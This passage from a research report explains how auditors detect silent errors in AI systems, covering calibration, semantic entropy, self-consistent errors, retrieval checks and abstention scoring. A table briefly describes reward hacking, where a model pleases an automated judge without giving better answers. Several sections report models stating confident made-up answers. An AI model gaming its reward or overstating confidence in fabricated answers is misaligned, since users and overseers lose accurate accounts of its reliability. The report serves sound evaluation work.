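The impossibility also requires an infinite list of worlds. If the list is finite, every world has a tell-tale, which contains, for each smaller world, one statement that the smaller world lacks. An auditor who can narrow the possibilities to a finite number can therefore avoid the impossibility, at least in principle, but doing so requires knowledge of the subject.

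The theorem supports the view that a collection of correct answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it cannot show that the auditor's standard for correctness is too generous. It does not prove that output-based audits must fail, since the detector in the game also has no access to confidence scores, reasoning or logs.

### What auditors already know

In practice, every auditor has more to go on than the record, because they know something about the subject and can often look up the rest. The invented court cases in *Mata v. Avianca* looked like real ones, but a search of a legal database would have exposed them. Bajaj describes a similar failure at Air Canada, where a chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. No part of the system compared the chatbot's claims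 with the airline's rules.

Both errors were in plain text, and the auditor would have needed nothing from inside the model to find them. The missing information was also easy to get. A company may already have information that the system's record lacks, as Air Canada did with its own fare rules.

An audit can also involve a lot of work without adding any outside information. Bajaj's example is Horizon, the accounting software that the UK Post Office used from 1999. Errors in its figures led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The Post Office logged and audited the figures, but according to Bajaj the audit treated the software's output as the truth. Comparing such figures with one another cannot expose an error that runs through all of them. Horizon was not AI, but an audit of an AI system can fail in the same way.

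### Structural and incidental blindness

Whether a silent error leaves the same record as a correct answer also depends on what the record contains. Bajaj distinguishes two ways a set of measurements can be blind to a failure. The blindness is incidental if the available signals could reveal the failure but nobody has set up the measurement needed. It is structural if no calculation on the available signals could distinguish the failing system from a healthy one.

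The distinction is useful because incidental blindness calls for another monitor, such as a filter for personal data in outputs, while structural blindness calls for a different kind of evidence, such as human judgements of quality. Bajaj considers most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures in the collection to be incidental, which suggests that many silent errors go undetected only because nobody was measuring the right thing.

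Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a software library from Hugging Face for training language models. One of its training methods, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, limits how far the model moves from a reference model. To do this it compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token (a word or part of a word). According to Bajaj, under one setting the program replaced the separate ratio for each token with the average over the whole sequence. The training went wrong, but the usual measurements looked healthy: the loss (the quantity that training reduces) fell, rewards rose and benchmark scores were plausible. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3, a language model. (The title that Bajaj cites for the correction describes the change the other way round, so the details are uncertain.)

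Bajaj calls this blindness structural, arguing that no measurement during training could have caught the bug without an external specification. But Bajaj's summary of the case also lists an audit of the ratios for each token as a way to detect it. The program already calculates these ratios, so an engineer could have recorded them without any new source of data. The blindness is therefore incidental by Bajaj's definition.

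Whether the blindness was structural or incidental depends on which signals count as available. It was structural for an engineer who saw only the loss, the rewards and the benchmark scores, but incidental for one who could print the ratios or read the public code. Either engineer also had to know from the specification that the method calls for a separate ratio for each token, because a fuller record would have supplied more evidence but not the standard for judging it.

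Bajaj discusses three other failures that can occur in training while the usual measurements look healthy. The source of the missing information differs among them:

| Failure | What would reveal it, according to Bajaj | Where that information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model learns to please an automated judge without giving better answers | Human judgements of the answers | People outside the training process |
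| Benchmark contamination: test questions leak into the training data | New test questions, or a test of whether the model has seen the old ones | New reference answers, or the model's own behaviour |
| Mode collapse: the model settles on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs | A measure of how varied the outputs are | The outputs themselves |

An auditor can detect mode collapse from outputs alone, but only by comparing many of them, because each may look good on its own. Bajaj cites a case from Pandey's research on AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

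### Finding that errors exist without finding them

Comparing outputs can also prove that some answers are wrong, even if none of them carries a flag. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a test in which a language model was asked three times for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A person has only one birthday, so an auditor can work out that at least two of these answers are wrong without knowing the date. But the auditor can't tell from the answers alone which one is right, if any. All three were wrong, because the birthday is in autumn.

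Totals can also show that a system has made errors without identifying them. Suppose that a system examines scans from 10,000 patients and reports a disease in 1,200 of them, while reliable health statistics imply that about 500 have it. At least about 700 of the reports must be false alarms, but the auditor cannot tell which. A matching total would prove much less, because the system could have reported the disease in the wrong 500 patients.

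*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner can conclude from contradictions alone. The learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one statement in each pair is true, but not which one. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, all the statements in group A are true and all those in group B are false, and in the second the reverse holds. If every pair takes one statement from each group, the pairs fit both worlds equally well. The learner could never tell from the pairs which group is false, however many it saw, but could tell from a single reference answer.

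One reference answer can also settle many cases when the pairs overlap. If exactly one of statements 1 and 2 is true, and exactly one of statements 2 and 3 is true, then statements 1 and 3 are either both true or both false. Checking any one of the three settles the other two, and the same holds for a chain of any length. Real contradictions are often less informative because both statements may be false, as with the birthdays.

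Sometimes the auditor does not need a reference answer. Li and colleagues also consider a case in which the learner knows that exactly one statement in the collection is false. Every contradictory pair must then include that statement, so two different pairs are enough to identify it. An auditor can see from the outputs which statements conflict, but must learn from another source that only one of them is false.

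## How far confidence scores can guide an audit

An auditor who has reviewed only the flagged answers does not know how many errors remain among the others. Because a system can attach a confidence score to every answer, the scores can be used to estimate that number without anyone checking the answers. The estimate's accuracy depends on where the scores come from and what kind of errors the system makes.

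### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one, so the simplest confidence score uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) takes their geometric mean. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score depends on the wording as well as the claim, so a correct answer in unusual words can score low.

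Gulati and Wunder used another method, asking the model whether its own answer is correct and taking the probability of "yes". Both methods require token probabilities. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most closed models, such as GPT-5, do not provide them.

An auditor can still ask a closed model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the answers tend to be rough. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary chat models gave multiples of five 91.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

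Semantic entropy measures how much the answer changes when the model answers the same question several times. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The auditor samples several answers, and a separate language model sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1843" and "the year was 1843" count as the same. The formula for the spread is

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

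where p is the share of the answers in each group. Suppose the museum's system dates the same letter ten times and gives 1843 six times, 1853 three times and 1848 once. The entropy is about 0.90, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

### What calibration leaves open

As in the worked example, even perfectly calibrated confidence scores do not identify which answers are wrong. A reviewer would have to check about 20 answers given at 95% confidence to find each error.

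Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which also reflects how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The random guesser averages 0.1875.

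*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 did worse than even a random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last with 0.367.

The gap between confidence and accuracy also varied with the type of question. Flash-Lite was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact words of well-known books, but slightly underconfident about questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. An average over all the questions would partly hide both problems.

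### Estimating the number of errors without reference answers

An answer with 97% confidence has a 3% chance of being wrong if the system is well calibrated. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of errors:

estimated errors = sum of (1 − confidence) over all the answers

An auditor can estimate the number of errors without any reference answers by adding up how far each answer's confidence falls below 100%. In the worked example, if the 9,000 unflagged answers average 96.7% confidence, the estimate is about 300 errors, which is the true number. Such methods are common for image classifiers and similar models. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) lists average confidence among the standard ways to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabeled data.

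Suppose the same 9,000 answers average 99% confidence. The scores then predict 90 errors, but there are still 300. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone that they are too high. One who trusted them would add 90 to the 500 errors from the flag review and get a total of 590 instead of 800. Error recall would then appear to be 85% instead of 62.5%, and residual risk 1% instead of 3.3%.

Figures from Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, show how large the mistake can be in practice. Sánchez gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In the "clean" condition the model received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the "buried" condition it had to search a larger collection. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Applying the sum to the results for two of the models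 gives these estimates:

| Model and condition | Answers with a stated confidence | Errors predicted by the sum | Errors according to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, clean | 123 | 2 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, buried | 123 | 3 | 26 |
| Fable 5, clean | 123 | 10 | 13 |
| Fable 5, buried | 118 | 14 | 23 |

The estimate for Fable 5 in the clean condition would be good enough for many purposes, but the one for GPT-5.6-sol is off by a factor of about ten. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all its clean answers.

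The grader sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", so the true error counts are probably somewhat lower. In another of Sánchez's results, 72% of the wrong answers across all six models in the buried condition came with a confidence of 80 or more, but that share falls to about 50% under a provisional rescoring. Many confident errors remained under every scoring Sánchez tried.

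Overconfidence at low scores is a poor guide to overconfidence at high ones, so checking how overconfident the system was on the flagged answers is not a reliable way to correct the estimate for the others. In the clean condition, Fable 5 was right on only 65% of the answers where it stated a confidence in the eighties. Where it stated 90 or more, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. A correction based on the less confident answers would have made the estimate for these worse.

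### Errors that cancel across subgroups

The number of errors predicted from confidence scores can also be right by luck. Suppose a system reads 1,000 forms and gives every reading 95% confidence, so the predicted number of errors is 50. It reads 900 typed forms with 98% accuracy and 100 handwritten ones with 68% accuracy, which makes 18 + 32 = 50 errors. The prediction is correct only because slight underconfidence about the many typed forms offsets serious overconfidence about the few handwritten ones. If the same system is then used in an office where 400 of every 1,000 forms are handwritten, it makes 12 + 128 = 140 errors per 1,000 forms, but the predicted number is still 50.

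One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li and Kamnitsas, 2026) does this for the classes that a model predicts. The paper notes that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, often more so when some classes are much rarer than others, and reports better estimates of accuracy on unlabelled data after adjusting the confidence for each class. This works only for groups that somebody has thought to separate, so it would not help with the forms if nobody had recorded which ones were handwritten.

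*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses an extreme case. Every answer has 80% confidence, and 80% of the answers are right. The wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. In this case the average is zero, yet anyone who separated out the questions about converting time could predict every error.

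Dey and colleagues also show what recalibration, which means adjusting the scores to match observed accuracy, can and cannot repair. They split the average squared error of a recalibrated score into three parts:

squared error = noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Noise is the uncertainty left after the auditor uses everything known about the question and answer. Mapping error is the gap between each score and the accuracy of answers with that score. Recalibration changes only the mapping error. If the system in the example had given every answer a score of 90%, its squared error would have been 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Lowering every score to 80%, the system's actual accuracy, reduces this to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden information, because the score does not distinguish time conversions from other questions.

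To find such groups, Dey and colleagues propose a test that subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome and checks whether the differences follow a pattern in some feature of the questions or answers. In the example, the differences average zero overall but −0.8 among the time conversions. The test requires reference answers for a sample of questions, and it can only find patterns in features the auditor chose to include.

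### Ranking answers by their confidence

An auditor can use confidence scores to decide which answers to check first even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. If a system overstates every confidence by 20 points, the order of its answers stays the same. The AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct answer, also stays the same. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently too high to use as a probability without recalibration, but was still useful for ranking.

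Confidence scores can often guide an audit well. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested 36 combinations of model and question set and found that accuracy increased with the agreement among a model's sampled answers. Stated confidence has also improved. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, its correlation with the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and only 0.48 for the others. Overconfidence still grew as questions became harder.

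Training can turn some silent errors into flagged ones. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5% before and 35.8% after). The smaller gap alone proves little, because a model that stated 36% every time would also have a tiny gap. But that model would have a Brier score of about 0.23, while the trained model's fell from 0.504 to 0.166, so the trained model had learned to be less confident when it was wrong.

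Reference answers can also improve the scores without any change to the model. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually test a model on questions with reference answers before release, but ignore those answers when they estimate its confidence. The paper reports that a small classifier trained on those answers, with existing uncertainty scores among its inputs, gave consistently better estimates. The best type of classifier varied by task.

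### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy detects an error only if the model's answers vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that the model repeats. They recorded the model's answer with randomness turned off, then sampled 15 more answers to the same question. When the original answer was wrong, they called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning and inconsistent if even one differed.

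In a comparison of nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, in which the wrong answer changes when the question is asked again. The number of self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but the errors that remain are harder to find by sampling several answers to the same question.

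Tan and colleagues then compared several detectors. For each model they built two test sets with the same correct answers and equal numbers of errors, one containing only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
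| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's score falls sharply, from 0.88 on inconsistent errors to 0.46 on consistent ones, but this follows almost entirely from how the two sets are defined. If every consistent error has an entropy of zero, a correct answer can at best tie with it, and any correct answer whose meaning varied across samples looks more suspicious than the errors do. No detector that relies on disagreement could do much better than 0.5 on that set. The inconsistent set contains only errors that show some disagreement, which inflates the 0.88. On an ordinary mixture of errors, the score would lie between the two.

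The results for the other detectors are more informative, since Tan and colleagues did not use those signals to sort the errors. Token probabilities did little better than guessing on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.63 across four models and two question sets. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, with a range from 0.53 to 0.75. A model may therefore express doubt about an answer that it would repeat every time. (Adding a classifier that reads a different model's internal activity improved detection further.)

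Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy further in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), they stated that confidently wrong answers are a separate problem from the one the method targets.

### Evidence from newer models

Tan and colleagues used fairly small, open models from 2024. Later studies of larger models suggest the same conclusion, but they are not exact replications because they define agreement differently.

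*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled 50 answers per question, about 265,000 in all. Agreement among the answers was related to correctness, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises the first paper's main results.

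Many of these errors recurred too consistently to be accidents of sampling. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of the cases were confidently wrong in every replication. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* acknowledges that some of these errors may be artefacts of the test. A model can favour an option because of its position in the list, and a minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

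*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared detectors based on agreement, token probabilities and a language model's verdict. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the best detector of each type had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best ones reached only 0.63 to 0.68. This fits the trend that Tan and colleagues found, since a stronger model gets the easy questions right and its remaining errors are more often ones it repeats confidently. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute, because they make up a larger share of the apparent errors when a model makes few real ones.

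All three types failed on questions that have no answer. The models made up confident replies to about nine in ten of these questions. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors that Chauhan tried did worse than guessing. Asking GPT-4o whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.33, so it tended to express more confidence in its made-up replies than in its acceptable ones.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, which weakens any check based on agreement. But reasoning models state their confidence more accurately in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a better Brier score at standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141). These findings are compatible because agreement and stated confidence are different signals. A model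 might give the same wrong answer 15 times and still put its confidence at 60%. For a reasoning model, an auditor may therefore learn more from asking for a percentage than from sampling again.

Consistency may even be a warning sign when comparing models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for their benchmark scores.

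Better formulas are unlikely to extract much more from the same samples. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network the full table of which sampled answers implied which others and trained it on labelled examples to predict errors. They used its performance to estimate the best that any method could do with this information, and the best existing method came very close. A more powerful network might do better, so the estimate is approximate. Performance rose clearly when they added answers from a second model.

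### When a system retrieves the wrong documents

Many systems look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) shows why this can make agreement between repeated answers misleading. In one test, a system had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument at Abydos. The right answer is Seti I, but the system looked up Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby, and answered "Ramesses II" all five times.

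The samples agreed because the system had retrieved much the same material each time. Resampling tests how the model reads that material, but not whether the system retrieved the right material.

Julka compared two kinds of retrieval on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. Dense retrieval finds passages close in meaning to the question, while the other kind uses a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other things joined by labelled links. All five sampled answers agreed in 59% of the errors with dense retrieval and 42% of those with the knowledge graph. A method that looks only for disagreement could therefore find at most 41% of the errors with dense retrieval and 58% with the knowledge graph.

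With the knowledge graph, the share of errors in which repeated answers agreed ranged from 8% on one set of clinical questions to 67% on yes/no/maybe biomedical questions, where repeated answers easily match. Taking more samples helped only a little. On one set, five samples agreed in 79% of the dense-retrieval errors, and 20 samples still agreed in 68%.

Answers can also agree for reasons other than bad retrieval, such as a false belief the model holds despite good documents, so Julka treats these percentages as upper limits on the size of the retrieval problem. They still directly measure the share of errors that this check missed. Among the errors where answers varied, disagreement was Julka's most dependable signal.

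#### Checking the answer against the documents

Julka adds two checks that use other parts of the system's record. In the evidence check, a language model classifies each retrieved passage as supporting the answer, contradicting it or doing neither. The retrieval check tests whether links in the knowledge graph connect the things named in the question to those named in the answer. In the Osireion case, the retrieval check passed because Ramesses II is connected to Abydos, but the evidence check caught the error because the retrieved passages contradicted the answer.

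Of the 141 knowledge-graph errors on which all five samples agreed, 134 failed at least one of the two added checks. That figure alone doesn't show that the checks separate errors from correct answers, because a check that fails most answers will also fail most errors. The retrieval check did about as well as guessing on two sets of general-knowledge questions (AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.54) and worse than guessing on a third (0.38). It did best on the clinical questions, which Julka had used to tune it.

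Sometimes a much simpler signal was enough to find the errors. Julka also ran a version of the system with its fallback methods switched off. On the clinical questions, this version made 48 errors with perfect agreement. In all 48, the search had returned nothing and the model had answered from memory. The system logged empty searches, so an auditor could have found every one of these errors by reading one field of the log. Asking the model for its confidence also worked well on the clinical questions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but was near chance on a set of questions that required several steps.

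#### What the combined rule certifies

Julka then combined the checks into a rule that certifies an answer as low-risk only if the samples largely agree, the passages do not contradict the answer and the graph supports it. The rule certified 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%), and 79 of those 86 (91.9%) were right, compared with 69.7% of all the answers. When the same number of answers were certified by agreement alone, 81.4% were right.

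Part of the improvement comes from which questions the rule selected. Of the 86 certified answers, 48 were to the clinical questions. All 48 were right, but the system was right on 94.6% of the clinical questions overall. On the other five sets, the rule certified 38 answers, of which 31 (81.6%) were right, compared with about 63% of all the system's answers on those sets. The rule still helped, but seven errors in 38 certified answers is a high rate for something labelled low-risk. At least one wrong answer in Julka's collection, about the Baltic Cup football tournament, passed all three checks.

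Failing the rule is very weak evidence of an error. About 32% of the 1,031 uncertified answers were wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. An auditor who reviewed all the uncertified answers would find 332 of the 339 errors, but would have to check 92% of all answers to do so.

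## Abstention and admissions of failure

A system can abstain from answering whenever its own confidence score falls below a threshold. This replaces some silent errors with visible non-answers, so users know to look elsewhere. As the worked example showed, it also withholds some right answers and does not stop wrong answers that score above the threshold.

An auditor counting abstentions must exclude refusals on policy grounds, which can look much the same, as Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*.

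### Errors among answered cases

To judge a system that abstains, an auditor needs to know its coverage and its error rate among answered cases, which is its wrong answers divided by its total answers. If a person handles every abstention, this error rate equals the residual risk.

When the error rate among answered cases is plotted against coverage, each threshold gives one point on the curve. In the worked example, a system that answers everything has 100% coverage and 8% errors. Abstaining on the 1,000 doubtful cases moves it to 90% coverage and 3.3% errors. With perfect scores, the curve would stay at zero up to 92% coverage, because 92% of the answers are right, then rise to 8% at full coverage. With scores that carried no information, it would be flat at 8%.

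Neither coverage nor the error rate means much without the other, since a system can avoid all errors by never answering. In the theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold for answering can never increase coverage, but notes that it can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose that, of the 9,000 unflagged answers, 6,000 have 95% confidence and include 120 errors, while 3,000 have 99% confidence and include 180. Answering only at 99% would cut coverage from 90% to 30% and raise the error rate from 3.3% to 6%. Measuring how the error rate changes with the threshold therefore requires reference answers.

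A system can also abstain without a confidence score. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes a design for company databases in which a language model helps the user phrase a question, but ordinary code looks up the figure. The code accepts only a fixed set of question types, and the system declines any other request. The user confirms the question before the lookup. Wu calls this structural abstention, as opposed to statistical abstention, which relies on estimated confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a similar point with an imaginary system that has a list of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never makes up an answer, but it has low coverage. Silent errors are still possible, because the database may be wrong or the user may confirm a question other than the one they meant.

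### When to send a case to a person

Reviewing a doubtful case costs money, and reviewers make mistakes too. Lonkar derives a rule for when a review is worth it. Let q be the probability that the system's answer is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the chance that the answer is still wrong afterwards. Releasing the answer has an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. Reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is cheaper when

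c + r × L < (1 − q) × L

and dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

Suppose a company uses an AI system to read totals from invoices. A wrong total costs $200 to correct, a review costs $4, and 3% of totals are still wrong after review. The system should send a total for review when its probability of being correct is below the threshold of 1 − 0.03 − 4 ÷ 200 = 0.95.

| Probability that the answer is right | Expected loss if released | Expected cost if reviewed |
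|---|---|---|
| 90% | $20 | $10 |
| 95% | $10 | $10 |
| 97% | $6 | $10 |

If an error cost $40, the threshold would fall to 0.87. If it cost $4, a review would always cost more than it saved. Systems should therefore hand over to a person at different confidence levels, depending on what their errors cost.

The rule deliberately lets some silent errors through. In the worked example, 300 of the 9,000 unflagged answers are wrong. At these prices, releasing all 9,000 loses 300 × $200 = $60,000. Reviewing them all costs $36,000 in fees and leaves 270 errors, which cost another $54,000. Releasing the answers is better because the review would remove only 30 errors for its $36,000.

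This depends on q being the true probability. If the scores were 97% but only 80% of the answers were right, a company following the rule would still release all 9,000 and lose $360,000, instead of spending $90,000 to review them. The rule also assumes r is the same for every case. A reviewer may do worse on the hard cases that get low scores, or may rarely spoil an answer that was already right. Lonkar therefore wants companies to record how often reviewers accept a wrong answer and how often they change a correct one.

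### Wrong answers and needless abstentions

An abstaining system can fail by answering when it should have abstained or by abstaining when it should have answered. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, measured both errors in a system that searches contracts for 41 kinds of information. The test asked one question per kind for each of 102 contracts, or 4,182 questions in total. For 2,938 of these, the expert annotators had marked no relevant passage, so the system should have returned nothing. It returned at least one passage for 1,335 of them (45.4%). These 1,335 questions produced 19,562 of the 30,464 passages a reviewer would have had to read.

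The system was a single older model, RoBERTa. Tekin also set its thresholds to find 90% of the relevant passages, without any limit on irrelevant ones, so the 45.4% reflects that choice as well as the model. (It found 82.2% of the relevant passages in the test.)

The system had the opposite failure with source code escrow, an arrangement to deposit a program's code with a third party. The contracts that Tekin used to set the thresholds had no examples of it, so the system returned nothing for this category in any of the 102 contracts. This was correct for the 101 contracts without such a clause, but the system missed all five passages in the one contract that had it. An auditor who looked only at wrongly answered questions would have rated this the best category.

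An auditor needs enough cases where the information is present to measure how often a system wrongly abstains, and enough where it is absent to measure how often it wrongly answers. Every test contract has a title and names its parties, so the test set can't be used to measure wrong answers of this kind for those two categories. Only nine of the 41 categories had at least 30 contracts with the information and 30 without it.

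### Patients released without review

Medical triage makes the first kind of failure more serious. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years. The system uses conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from patients with known outcomes. For each new patient it produces a set of possible outcomes, and the thresholds are meant to make 90% of these sets include the true one. The system releases a patient without review if the set contains only survival, and a person reviews everyone else.

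Li and colleagues tested this on 123 patients, 28 of whom died within two years. They split the patients at random 200 times and averaged the results. A model based on clinical data sent every patient to review when it used its original scores. The researchers then adjusted the scores because deaths were less common in this group than in the training group. The review rate fell to 42.5%, while the share of prediction sets that included the true outcome barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. The adjustment succeeded by those two measures, but the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

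The system can meet its 90% target and still miss many deaths, because the target is an average over all patients. The system may be wrong about 10% of patients, and only 22.8% of all patients died. If every mistake concerned a patient who died, the system would miss 0.10 ÷ 0.228, or about 44%, of the deaths.

Using a separate threshold for each outcome cut the share of deaths released to 1.7% but sent 95.6% of patients to review. With a 90% target, the method needs at least nine deaths among the patients used to set the thresholds, and there were about seven on average. When there are fewer than nine, the system cannot rule out death for any patient. The error rate was therefore low mostly because the system released hardly anyone.

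With so few patients, the exact percentages are unreliable. A second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the deaths both before and after the adjustment, so the adjustment doesn't always cause the problem. Auditors should count the serious cases among those the system released, since neither the review rate nor the average accuracy of the sets reveals them.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

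Language models abstain too rarely, partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Both know 700 of the answers and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when it doesn't know scores 700 and makes no errors. The model that guesses scores about 730, so it ranks higher despite giving about 270 wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer with made-up content. *Evaluating large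 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, makes the same argument about accuracy scores.

The proposed remedy is to tell the model a threshold t and subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

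p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model scores best by answering only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 points for 0.75.) With a penalty of 1 point, the guessing model in the example would score about 460 and the abstaining one 700. The invoice company's threshold of 0.95 would correspond to a penalty of 19 points.

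The preprint recommends adding this scoring to the main benchmarks. It argues that a separate hallucination test would have little effect if all the tests that determine a model's ranking still rewarded guessing.

### Whether models obey a stated threshold

Telling a model the threshold does not ensure that it uses it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. The prompt gave an equivalent rule in which an abstention earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

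| Prompt | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and the "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on abstention, while the threshold had almost none. Under the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. An auditor who tested only one threshold, with the extra line included, might have mistaken the 91% for caution, but the models were responding to the wording.

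Moon's test of obedience doesn't require knowing how sure a model really is. If its beliefs stay the same, a model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one. Under the rule alone, the models broke this requirement on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. (Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may itself have changed the model's beliefs.)

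To find needless abstentions, an auditor needs to know what the system would have answered, which Moon learned by telling the models never to abstain. At a threshold of t = 0.5, one version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions with the extra line, and 32% of its withheld answers were right. Those abstentions may still have been right, because at this threshold a model should decline a question if its chance of being right is below 50%. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which a separate program decided whether to answer by comparing the threshold with the model's confidence, which Moon had recalibrated using reference answers. At t = 0.5, this program answered 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right, so the models could have answered many more questions than they did.

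The external program does follow the threshold, but it depends on suitable reference answers. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included more obscure facts, the program scored worse at t = 0.75 than a system that never answers.

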